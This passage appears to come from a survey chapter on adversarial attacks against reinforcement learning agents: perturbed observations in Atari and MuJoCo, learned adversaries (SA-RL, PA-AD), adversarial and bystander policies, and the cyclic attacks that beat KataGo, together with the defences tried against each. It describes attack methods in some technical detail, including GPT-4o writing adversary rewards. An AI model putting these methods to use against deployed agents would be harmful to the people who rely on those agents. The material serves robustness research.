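Lin and colleagues also tried to lure the agent to a target state. They trained a network to predict future frames from the current frame and a series of actions. At each step, the adversary samples 2,000 action sequences, keeps the 400 predicted to end closest to the target state, and samples new sequences similar to those. It then perturbs the frame so that the agent takes the first action of the best sequence. After the agent moves, the adversary plans again from the new frame, so the attack can still succeed if one perturbation fails.

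The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games for targets up to 40 steps ahead. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and make the future harder to predict. The targets were states that a random series of actions had reached from the same starting point. The experiment shows that an adversary can steer an agent, but it doesn't test whether the adversary can steer it to the most dangerous states.

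### The state-adversarial decision process

These tactics reduce the agent's score, but they don't show how far a better adversary could reduce it. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the state-adversarial Markov decision process to define the worst case. For each state $s$, it adds to the ordinary model a set $B(s)$ of all the false states the adversary may show the agent. For images, $B(s)$ usually contains every image within $\epsilon$ of the true one.

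An adversary $\nu$ is a function that picks a false state $\nu(s)$ from $B(s)$. The agent chooses its action from $\pi(a \mid \nu(s))$, but the next state and the reward still depend on the true state $s$.

For a fixed policy, the strongest adversary brings the value of every state down to

$$\tilde{V}(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde{V}(s')\big]$$

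Here $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$. The false state $\hat{s}$ appears only inside the policy because it affects only the choice of action. The last term, $\tilde{V}(s')$, is the value of the next state when the attack continues. Zhang and colleagues proved that applying this equation repeatedly to any initial guess for $\tilde{V}$ converges to the true worst-case value. In a small environment, a computer can therefore find the strongest adversary exactly.

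In this model, a policy that performs well without an adversary can do very badly under attack. In a three-state example, the policy that is best in normal conditions earns no reward under attack, while a policy that acts at random earns as much as it did before, because it ignores what it sees. The researchers also proved that against the strongest possible adversary, there may be no policy based only on the current observation that is best from every state.

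One attack on DQN agents playing Atari games used ten steps of projected gradient descent to alter each frame, changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range. The Pong agent, which had won every game 21–0, lost every game 0–21. The average score in Freeway fell from 34 to 0, and in BankHeist from 1,308 to 56.

### Why the worst action now may not be the worst attack

In all the attacks so far except the luring attack, the adversary chooses each perturbation for its immediate effect on the agent's action. Sometimes it steers the agent towards the action with the lowest Q-value, but $Q_\pi$ counts future rewards as if the agent will see correctly from the next step onwards, which is wrong if the adversary intends to keep attacking.

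Suppose the warehouse robot reaches a junction and the adversary can make it take any of three routes. The route straight ahead leads to the delivery point. The left route leads into a dead end and wastes time, and the right route runs along the edge of a loading dock and is safe as long as the robot can see the edge.

| First move | Return if the attack then stops | Return if the attack continues for one more step |
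|---|---|---|
| Ahead | 10 | 9 |
| Left | 4 | 3 |
| Right | 8 | −100 |

The first column of returns is $Q_\pi$. An adversary that minimizes it sends the robot left, where the robot still earns 3 even after a second attack. A better adversary sends the robot right, which does little harm at first, and then hides the edge of the dock. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, call attacks that don't plan ahead "myopic". They sorted the existing step-by-step methods into four types and proved that these methods can miss the strongest attack.

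A policy may be vulnerable to this kind of attack even without a neural network. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used exact tables of values to compute the best policy for a small grid with a goal and several traps. They then let an adversary report the agent's position as one of the four neighbouring cells. The strongest adversary could repeatedly steer the agent into a trap.

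An agent can be vulnerable because its network misreads slightly altered inputs, or because its plan leaves no margin for being wrong about where it is. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the second problem with two bridges over a valley, one short and narrow, the other longer but wide. The short bridge is better in clear weather, but the wide one may be safer in fog. An agent whose network responds more smoothly to its input won't necessarily choose the wide bridge.

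### Adversaries that learn

The equation for $\tilde{V}$ has the same form as the one for an ordinary decision problem, with the adversary in the role of the agent. The adversary's actions are the false observations it can show the victim, and its reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed. Zhang and colleagues used this equivalence in 2021 to train adversaries with ordinary reinforcement learning, a method that later papers call SA-RL.

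At each step, the adversary's network reads the true state $s$ and outputs a change $\Delta$. The program clips $s + \Delta$ to stay within $B(s)$ and shows the result to the victim. The victim acts and receives a reward $r$, and the adversary receives $-r$. Over many episodes, the adversary learns which early mistakes lead to larger losses later. It needs no access to the victim's weights or gradients, but it must run the victim many times.

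The experiments used MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which agents control jointed robots. Each agent receives between 11 and 111 numbers describing its body, rather than an image. Sun and colleagues later repeated the tests with the same budgets. The table gives average returns, and a lower return means a stronger attack. Robust Sarsa, from the 2020 work on state-adversarial processes, is the strongest of the older methods listed. It estimates the victim's Q-values and looks for the observation that leads to the lowest-valued action.

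| Simulated robot | Size of observation | No attack | Random noise | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker | 17 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 111 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

The Robust Sarsa attack could make the HalfCheetah and Ant robots stop moving, which left them with a small positive return. The SA-RL attack made them run in the wrong direction, so their returns became negative.

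SA-RL works poorly when the observation is an image, because the adversary must learn to choose thousands of pixel changes at every step. Sun and colleagues' solution, PA-AD (last column of the table), divides the work between a "director" and an "actor". The director is a network trained by reinforcement learning. If the victim always takes its highest-rated action, the director picks which wrong action the victim should take next. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, so this is a far smaller problem than choosing an image. The actor is an ordinary gradient-based attack that looks for a perturbation within the budget that makes the victim take that action. If the victim instead samples its actions from a set of probabilities, the director picks a direction in which to shift those probabilities, and the actor shifts them as far as the budget allows.

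Sun and colleagues attacked a DQN agent playing Pong by changing each pixel by at most 0.0002, about a twentieth of one brightness step. The agent normally won by 21 points. An attack that minimized the probability of its preferred action made it lose by 10, while one that pushed it toward the action with the lowest Q-value only reduced its winning margin to 14. PA-AD made the agent lose every point, while SA-RL, with the same amount of training, had almost no effect. In RoadRunner, PA-AD cut the agent's score from 46,278 to 0, while the best of the other attacks cut it to 5,765.

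An attacker gains the most from planning ahead when its budget is small. At a budget of 1/255, attacking each frame separately already made a Pong agent lose every point, so a learned adversary could not have done more damage.

PA-AD uses the victim's weights, which SA-RL doesn't, so part of its advantage comes from extra knowledge. Sun and colleagues proved that an exact solution to the director's problem gives the strongest possible attack, but training finds only an approximate solution. In HalfCheetah, PA-AD did less damage than SA-RL, so at least one of the two learned adversaries was not optimal in practice. A victim's return under a learned attack is therefore only an upper limit on its worst-case return, just as a classifier's measured accuracy under attack is an upper limit on its worst-case accuracy.

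### Attacks on actions

Sun and colleagues point out that changing what an agent sees has the same effect as replacing its policy. If the adversary turns state $s$ into $h(s)$, the agent behaves as though its policy were

$$\pi_h(a \mid s) = \pi(a \mid h(s))$$

An attack on actions also replaces the policy, but it alters the command after the network has chosen it. The director in PA-AD already learns which wrong actions do the most harm, so an adversary with access to the motors could carry out the same plan without an actor.

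An observation attack can produce only actions that the victim would choose for some image within the budget, so it fails if every such image leads to the same action. This stability does not protect against an attack on actions. To withstand one, the agent has to avoid states where a single wrong move would be disastrous. Nakanishi and colleagues note that much of the research on actions models the disturbance as noise during execution, which is usually a milder threat than an adversary that plans.

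### What recent work adds

Nakanishi and colleagues were still building on SA-RL and PA-AD in 2025. Their contribution is mainly a defence, but it also makes a strong adversary easier to obtain. Training an agent and an adversary in turn roughly doubles the number of environment runs, because each learns from its own runs. Nakanishi and colleagues proved that the adversary's value for a state is the negative of the agent's value under attack, so an estimate of the agent's worst-case Q-values is enough to choose harmful perturbations without training a separate adversary.

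They also penalize the adversary for departing from an assumed distribution of errors. This could make the attack more realistic, since the distribution could describe the errors of a particular sensor. In their implementation, however, all errors within the usual limit are equally likely.

Robustness tests have not always included the strongest attacks. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) built a common toolkit for testing agents because researchers had been using their own code, budgets and measures, which made results hard to compare. They tested 192 combinations of attack and defence on a simulated lunar lander and a motorway driving task. The toolkit's three gradient-based attacks are the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent, and a method that changes only the few most influential numbers. All three work from the current observation and don't plan ahead, so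 an agent that withstands them could still fail against SA-RL or PA-AD.

### Could anyone carry out such an attack?

The main objection to this research is that few real attackers can edit an agent's input. Someone who can rewrite the numbers that enter a robot's network has probably broken into its computer, and could then send commands straight to the motors. The objection is stronger for the smallest budgets, because a change of 0.0002 or 0.001 would normally disappear when a camera rounds each pixel to one of 256 levels. The attacker would have to insert the change after the rounding. The attacks by Lin and colleagues, at up to 0.007, and those at 1/255 are large enough to survive rounding, but they still require control over individual pixels in each frame.

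One reply is that the adversary can represent sensor error as well as a person. Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper describes a car that relies on GPS and crashes into a wall because its measured position is slightly wrong. In this interpretation, $B(s)$ contains the errors that a sensor might make, and the adversary stands for the worst of them. This is a good reason to study the worst case, but little evidence of how often it occurs. In the Ant task, random errors within the budget reduced the average return by only 7%, whereas SA-RL made it negative. Ordinary sensor noise is very unlikely to produce a long series of errors that all push the robot towards the same failure.

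An attacker could also alter the scene instead of the camera feed. Huang and colleagues suggest that paint on a road might confuse a self-driving car, and Lin and colleagues make a similar suggestion about traffic signs. Both cite a 2016 demonstration by Alexey Kurakin and colleagues that adversarial examples can fool image classifiers in the physical world. But a painted mark has to work from many distances and angles, and the attacker can't recompute it as the car moves.

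The experiments on games provide some indirect evidence that physical attacks could work. The $\ell_1$ attacks changed a few pixels by a lot, as a sticker would, and they transferred well between policies. Kos and Song's perturbations also stayed effective when reused for several frames. However, all the agents played video games or controlled simulated robots, and the adversary always altered the input digitally. The results strongly suggest that the policies are fragile, but they are much weaker evidence that an outsider could exploit that fragility in a working robot.

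## Can an opponent defeat an agent by its behaviour alone?

An attacker who can't tamper with a robot's camera feed can still influence what the camera records by moving in front of it. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) tested whether this is enough to defeat a trained agent. The adversary controls one body in an environment it shares with the victim, and can't edit the victim's observations directly. For example, a pedestrian can change what a self-driving car sees by stepping off the kerb, but can't add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. A trader can place orders that show up in a rival program's market data, but can't alter anyone else's orders.

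The adversary can play against the victim any number of times but has no access to the victim's weights. Gleave and colleagues also assume that the victim's policy stays fixed, because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it to avoid new problems that further training could introduce. Gong and Yang (2022) similarly argue that developers are unlikely to let self-driving cars update their policies on the road.

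### From two players to one

If the policy $\pi_\nu$ of the victim $\nu$ is fixed, the victim's action is just another source of chance. From the point of view of the adversary $\alpha$, the probability of each next state is

$$P_\alpha(s' \mid s, a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_\nu} \pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)$$

For example, suppose the warehouse robot turns left 80% of the time when another robot is parked at a junction. A hostile robot that parks there can learn this frequency the same way it learns how often its own wheels slip. The adversary's reward becomes an average over the victim's actions too, so the adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process with one player. It doesn't know $P_\alpha$, because it doesn't know $\pi_\nu$, but it can use reinforcement learning without either.

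SA-RL relies on the same reduction, except that its adversary chooses false observations instead of physical movements.

### A blocker that never stands up

Gleave and colleagues attacked agents that Trapit Bansal and colleagues released in 2018. The agents control humanoid robots in the MuJoCo simulator, and each one observes its own body and the positions of its opponent's joints. In "You Shall Not Pass", a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. "Kick and Defend" is a penalty shootout between a kicker and a goalie. In "Sumo Humans", each of two wrestlers tries to stay standing until the other falls.

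The victims had trained by self-play for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps, against randomly chosen earlier versions of their opponents. Each adversary trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many, in about eight hours on four processor cores. It received a reward only at the end of a game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. For each victim, the researchers trained five adversaries from different random starting weights and kept the best.

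The table gives win rates against one victim in each game, from Gleave and colleagues' presentation of the work.

| Game | Role of the adversary | Normal opponent wins | Adversary wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | Blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Kick and Defend | Goalie | 80% | 93% |
| Sumo Humans | Wrestler | 71% | 63% |

Neither the adversarial blocker nor the adversarial goalie stands up. The blocker falls to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner loses its balance and falls without the blocker touching it.

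A sumo wrestler loses as soon as it falls, so the adversary in that game needed a different strategy and learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against the other two victims the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than the best normal opponents did.

### Confusing the runner or obstructing it

A blocker lying on the ground might win simply by being in the way. To rule this out, Gleave and colleagues "masked" the runner by replacing the blocker's position in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical starting position. The masked runner used the same policy but couldn't see what the blocker was doing.

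| | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial blocker | 86% | 1% |

The masked runner beat the adversary in 99% of games. If the adversary had been winning by physical obstruction, hiding the opponent from the runner would have made it lose more often, as it did against the normal blocker. So the adversary must win through what the runner sees. An ideal reasoner never does worse with more information, since it can ignore whatever doesn't help, but the runner's network evidently can't ignore the adversary's posture. Masking isn't a practical defence, though, because the runner needs to see normal blockers. This adversary had also trained only against the runner that could see, and a new one trained against the masked runner might learn to trip it.

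The researchers also tested whether any strange opponent would confuse the victims, using one that moved at random and another that lay limp. Both won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and the sumo games. They won 30% to 50% in Kick and Defend, where a goalie who stays near the goal wins whenever the kicker fails to score.

The activity inside the victims' networks supports the same conclusion. Gleave and colleagues recorded the outputs of each victim's hidden layers during games against a normal opponent and fitted a statistical model to them. Under this model, the victim's activity was least probable when it played the adversary, but only slightly more probable when it played the random opponent. Since the random opponent almost never won in two of the three games, unfamiliarity alone can't explain the defeats.

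The linear explanation of adversarial examples implies that an adversary who controls more of the input should do more damage. Gleave and colleagues tested this by repeating the sumo game with four-legged "Ant" robots. An Ant's joint positions take up 15 numbers in the victim's observation, compared with 24 for a humanoid's. The adversary won far less often with Ants than with humanoids. However, a four-legged robot is also harder to knock over, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of controlling less of the input.

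Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, ran a cleaner test with a game called Simple Push. One player knows which of two landmarks is the target, and the other has to work it out by watching. The attack failed in the original game. The researchers then let each player send the other a token at every step that had no effect on the physics or rewards. The attack succeeded when there were 50 or 100 possible tokens, but not when there were 10. The best policy would ignore the tokens, so they only gave the adversary control over more of the victim's input.

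### Retraining the victim

The obvious defence is to train the victim against the adversary. When Gleave and colleagues did this in the game You Shall Not Pass, the adversary's win rate fell from 86% to about 10%. But a runner trained only against the adversary could no longer play well against the normal blocker. Training against a random mix of both opponents worked better, though the normal blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%.

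Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners. These won at least as often as the first adversary had against the original runner. In the example they presented, the new adversary beat the retrained runner in 88% of games and the original runner in 76%, by lying flat on the ground and tripping the runner. The retrained runner was no safer overall, but retraining seems to have removed the first weakness, which had let an adversary win without contact. Gleave and colleagues took this as a reason to try the defence on a larger scale.

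### Why self-play leaves weaknesses

Self-play resembles adversarial training, because in a zero-sum game every training opponent is trying to make the agent lose. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) notes that idealized forms of self-play provably reach a Nash equilibrium. Real training can fall short of this. Czempin and Gleave point out that an agent's network may be unable to represent the best policy, or training may get stuck before finding it. Two players can also settle into a local equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its policy slightly but a very different policy would win. An adversary that starts from random weights isn't confined to policies close to the ones self-play found. Self-play probably never produced the contorted blocker because lying on the ground almost always loses unless the posture is exactly right.

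Self-play can also cycle through policies without improving. This can happen when a game isn't transitive, meaning its policies can't be ranked so that higher ones always beat lower ones. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an agent may switch from rock to paper to scissors and back. The masking results don't allow such a ranking, even though sumo and football look transitive because professionals reliably beat amateurs. The masked runner does much better than the normal runner against one blocker and much worse against the other.

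The usual measure of such weaknesses is exploitability, which is how much the best possible opponent gains against a policy compared with what it would gain against perfect play:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi_\nu) = \max_{\pi_\alpha} J_\alpha(\pi_\alpha, \pi_\nu) - v^*$$

Here $J_\alpha$ is the adversary's expected return, and $v^*$ is its return when both sides play an equilibrium. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) explain in *Approximate Exploitability* that computing the maximum requires searching the whole game, which is impossible for large games. They instead trained an opponent to approximate the maximum, and this opponent learned to exploit an AlphaZero-style agent trained by self-play.

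A trained adversary gives only a lower bound on exploitability. Nobody knows $v^*$ for You Shall Not Pass, but if the runner and the normal blocker had been in equilibrium, no blocker could have won more than 47% of games. The adversary won 86%, so they were not in equilibrium. A failed attack would not have shown that they were. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) applied the same method to a seven-player game. An opponent trained against six copies of a fixed agent scored at least 54%, when an equal share would have been 14.3%.

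Self-play does make some agents harder to exploit. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained opponents against saved versions of Solly, an agent that plays Liar's Poker, in a small three-player version of the game. The opponents gained about 1.0 per round against a version trained for only 10,000 steps, and less against later versions. Solly learned with R-NaD, a form of self-play designed to approach equilibrium, so the result may not carry over to the simpler self-play used to train the humanoid robots.

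Czempin and Gleave tried training an agent against a population of opponents, hoping that more variety would leave it with fewer weaknesses. In Laser Tag, a game on a grid, adversaries needed on average less than 60% of the victim's training time to beat an agent trained by ordinary self-play. They needed almost twice as long to beat an agent trained against 80 opponents, but they still beat it, and training all the opponents took about 80 times as much computation. In Simple Push, training against two opponents gave as much protection as training against sixteen, possibly because the game allows only a few distinct strategies.

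### Can an adversary exploit any fixed policy?

In a two-player zero-sum game, a victim that never changes can still be unbeatable on average, however much the adversary practises. This is possible because a fixed policy can include chance. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player who picks each move at random with equal probability can't lose on average, even to an opponent who knows the policy exactly. So a fixed policy doesn't by itself explain why a victim loses.

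The masking results can illustrate this. Suppose the runner decides at random before each game whether to look at the blocker, and looks with probability $p$. The normal blocker then wins $47p + 78(1-p)$ percent of games, and the adversarial one wins $86p + 1(1-p)$ percent. When $p$ is about 0.66, each blocker wins about 57% of games. This policy is fixed, and both blockers could know it, but the runner's worst result against them is far better than the 86% of games it loses to the adversarial blocker when it always looks. A third blocker might still do better against this mixture.

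Policies trained in practice usually fall short of equilibrium, so a determined adversary can exploit most of them to some extent. How serious this is depends on how much the victim loses and how little effort the attack takes. Here, eight hours of training produced a blocker that nearly doubled the normal win rate by lying on the ground, and the masked runner shows that the victim already had the physical skill to beat it. But the adversary needed 20 million steps of practice against the victim, and Czempin and Gleave suggest that owners could limit such practice by restricting how often outsiders can query a policy. All the victims also came from one set of simulated games, and the adversary's movements translated very directly into the numbers the victim observed.

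The objection is stronger when a game is not zero-sum. Drivers benefit from relying on each other, and a driver could rule out every malicious collision only by not driving. Gleave and colleagues kept to zero-sum games because even the best policy may be exploitable in a collaborative one. Czempin and Gleave describe a fairer test for driving, from 2021, in which Kuutti and colleagues allowed adversarial cars to cause only collisions that the victim could have prevented. The victims were still vulnerable.

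### Better-designed adversaries

Later researchers mostly kept the fixed victim and changed how the adversary learns. *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) added a term to the adversary's objective that favours large changes in the victim's actions. *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) dropped the assumption that the victim's loss equals the adversary's gain. MADRID, a method in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), searches for situations where the victim's policy fails, without training an adversary.

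In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) used the language model GPT-4o to write the adversary's reward function. In each of four rounds, GPT-4o proposed four reward functions, and the researchers briefly trained an adversary with each. GPT-4o then picked the most successful one as the starting point for the next round. After the last round, the researchers trained the adversary further on critical states, the moments when a random action by the victim would do the most damage.

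Their attack, ARCS, did much better than their rerun of the 2019 attack. The table shows both alongside the win rates that Gleave and colleagues originally reported.

| Game | 2019 attack, original result | 2019 attack, rerun | GPT-4o's reward | Full ARCS attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo Humans | 63% | 37% | 60% | 65% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 86% | 51% | 80% | 85% |
| Kick and Defend | 93% | 68% | 87% | 91% |

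Most of ARCS's improvement over the rerun came from GPT-4o's reward, but the full attack only matches the original results. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the rerun may have used different victims or settings, or averaged over adversaries instead of keeping the best. In three driving tasks, ARCS succeeded 54% to 60% of the time, compared with 27% to 33% for the rerun.

The reward for Sumo Humans increases when the adversary stands upright and controls the ring, and it puts more weight on fighting as the adversary's win rate rises. Any good wrestler would do these things, and Jiang and colleagues report no masking test, so some of their adversaries may have won by playing well rather than by confusing the victim.

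### Attacks by bystanders

An adversary can be a neutral agent instead of an opponent. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) trains adversaries that share the victim's environment but take no part in its task. In the warehouse, this could be another company's robot that never handles the same shelves.

The reduction to one player still works if every other agent's policy is fixed, but a bystander may not know the victim's reward or see the whole environment. *SUB-PLAY* notes that earlier attacks mostly assumed a complete view. Peng and colleagues therefore rewarded the adversaries for visible signs of failure, such as damage to the victims or delays to their task. They also trained a network with memory, $M$, to estimate the reward at each step from the adversaries' partial observations $o_t$. The estimates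 only had to add up to the final outcome $R$, which the adversaries learned at the end of the game:

$$L = \Big(R - \sum_t M(o_t)\Big)^2$$

In the strategy game StarCraft II, the victims fought an army controlled by the game's own program while neutral units moved around them. These units could not attack the victims directly. Across four maps, the victims' win rate fell from at least 95% to 10% or less. In a driving simulator, three adversarial cars cut the success rate from 100% to 12% on a highway and from 72% to 28% at an intersection.

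These are large effects, but the victims had trained with neutral units that moved at random, so they had no practice against hostile ones. Peng and colleagues also report no masking test. The neutral agents may have confused the victims or simply blocked their way, and blocking is especially plausible on a road.

Retraining had much the same drawback as in You Shall Not Pass. On one StarCraft II map, it raised the victims' win rate under attack from 0% to 80%, but lowered their win rate without an attack from 95% to 35%. Peng and colleagues also tested the defence from *PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which has a provable guarantee for two-player games. The defended victim won 82% of games against the original neutral attackers, but only 38% after the researchers changed the number of attackers and retrained them.

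## Does superhuman skill protect an agent? The evidence from Go

The simulated wrestlers and footballers that Gleave and colleagues attacked were clumsy by human standards, so perhaps only mediocre agents are vulnerable to such attacks. Go provides a harder test because its best programs beat human professionals. Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that games like Go become more transitive as players improve. If so, an opponent that beats a top program but loses to beginners should be very hard to find.

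In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public. The figures differ between versions of the paper, and those used here come from the one published at the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning.

### Stones, groups and search

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Stones of the same colour that are connected along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures the group and removes it from the board. A group is dead if its owner can no longer save it, even while it is still on the board.

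A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the computer rules in these experiments, players score one point for each of their stones and for each empty space in an area that only their stones border. Human players agree which stones are dead and remove them before scoring. The computer rules skip this step, so a few dead stones left inside an opponent's area can stop the opponent from scoring its empty spaces.

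KataGo's network has two main outputs. Its policy gives a probability for each possible move, and its value estimates the chance of winning. KataGo can play from the policy alone, but it normally explores possible continuations first, using Monte Carlo tree search. The search starts at the current position and repeatedly steps from a position $x$ to the next position $c$ with the highest score:

$$\bar{V}(c) + \alpha \, \hat{\pi}(c) \, \frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

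$\bar{V}(c)$ is the average value of the positions already explored from $c$ onwards, $S(c)$ is the number of those positions, and $\hat{\pi}(c)$ is the policy's probability for the move that leads to $c$. The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term, which favours promising moves that the search has rarely tried. On the opponent's turns, the search applies the same rule from the opponent's side. When it reaches a new position, it adds that position to the tree and starts again from the top. Each pass through the tree is called a visit. After the search, KataGo favours the move it has explored most.

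The number of visits per move measures how much KataGo searches. Wang and colleagues estimate that without search it plays like a weak professional, and that beyond 128 visits it plays better than any human. But the search relies on the network's value estimates. If the network misjudges a type of position, more visits help only once the search reaches far enough ahead to find positions that the network judges correctly.

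KataGo learned by self-play. Training adjusted the policy to match the moves the search preferred, and the value to predict who won. The version under attack had learned from about 57 million games. Its training took at least 15,881 GPU-days, each equal to one day of computing on a V100, a graphics processor used in data centres.

### Training against a frozen KataGo

As in the attacks on the humanoid robots, the victim's policy stayed fixed while the adversary trained against it. The adversary could also run KataGo's network on any position, but it could not read the weights or compute gradients. Anyone with a copy of the program has at least this much access.

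The adversary's network was much smaller than KataGo's and started from random weights. It learned in much the same way as KataGo, except that it played every game against KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Wang and colleagues also changed its search so that, in positions where KataGo was to move, it sampled a move from KataGo's policy. This underestimated KataGo because it ignored KataGo's own search, but simulating that search at every step would have taken far more computation.

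The adversary started against early, weak versions of KataGo, because it would have learned little from losing every game to a strong one. It moved on to a stronger version each time its win rate passed a threshold. Once it could beat the newest version with search turned off, the researchers gradually raised KataGo's search to 131,072 visits.

### Passing too early

The first adversary trained for 20.4 GPU-days, or 0.13% of KataGo's training compute, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It secured one corner and left weak stones scattered over the rest of the board. KataGo passed as if it had already won, the adversary passed too, and most of KataGo's territory did not count because of the stray stones. KataGo won only three of 250 sampled games, although its value output after its last move put its chance of winning above 99.5%.

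By human scoring, KataGo would have won many of these games. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under the computer rules and that they had switched off its optional features for human scoring. So the pass was a real mistake, but it was easy to prevent. The adversary could no longer exploit KataGo when it searched with 32 or more visits. The adversary also lost all 1,000 test games when KataGo had a hand-written rule against early passing.

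### Capturing a ring

Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against KataGo with the passing rule in place. The adversary first builds a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that join up into a ring, and the adversary slowly encloses the ring from the outside. KataGo could still save its stones, often by capturing the small group in the middle, but it plays elsewhere until the adversary can capture the entire ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning is above 99% for most of the game, and often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

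The table shows the results of this "cyclic" attack against KataGo without the passing rule.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The last figure is the least certain, because it comes from few games and an appendix to the same paper gives 76.7%. At 10 million visits, KataGo would need more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The adversary used 600 visits per move and had trained for about 2,223 GPU-days, 14% of KataGo's total. An earlier version, trained for 7.6% of KataGo's total, already won 94% of games against KataGo with the passing rule and 4,096 visits.

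More search helped KataGo. The researchers took ten positions in which it had made a losing move at 1,600 visits and gave it 500,000 visits instead. It chose a winning move in eight of them. But the adversary partly made up for this by setting its traps further ahead. When it beat KataGo at 10 million visits, KataGo's last chance to escape came 8.4 moves before the capture on average, compared with 6.4 in games with much less search. In five positions from games KataGo had lost at 1 million visits, it still chose a losing move with 1 billion visits.

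The ring shape itself seems to mislead the network. In one position from a real game, changing the colour of a single stone broke the ring but barely changed the true state of play, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

### A program that beats KataGo and loses to beginners

The adversary plays Go badly. Wang and colleagues put it on KGS, a public Go server, where it played more than 2,300 games and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, the level of a novice. A novice on the research team also beat it. The adversary therefore loses to amateurs even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Its search modeled its human opponents as if they played like KataGo, which may have weakened it a little.

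This loop rules out the explanation that the researchers had only found a more efficient way to train a strong player. It also counts against the idea that high skill makes Go nearly transitive.

The same weakness exists in other Go programs. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both of which probably play at a superhuman level. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat such programs.

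People can use the method much more effectively. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from records of the adversary's games and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on KGS. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Without computer help, he beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each. Other players have since used the attack on further programs. Limiting how often outsiders can query a policy, as Czempin and Gleave suggest, may therefore offer little protection if attackers can practise on a similar public program.

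### Defending KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, changed its training so that 0.08% of self-play games started from hand-picked positions with a ring attack in progress. Within months, the original adversary almost never won. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of games against the updated KataGo at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) followed this defence for another year and tried two more. The table gives results from the full version of their paper (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024). The last column gives the compute used to train the adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, as a percentage of the compute used to train the victim. The original ring attack comes to 10% here instead of 14%, because they estimate that KataGo's training took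 more compute.

| Defence | New attack | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Hand-built positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Hand-built positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, ninth-round adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
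| Nine rounds of training | Ring, ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, separate adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The gift attack relies on Go's ban on moves that recreate an earlier board position, rather than on rings. The adversary sets up a situation where KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back. The rule blocks the recapture, and a dead group of the adversary's stones comes back to life. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves.

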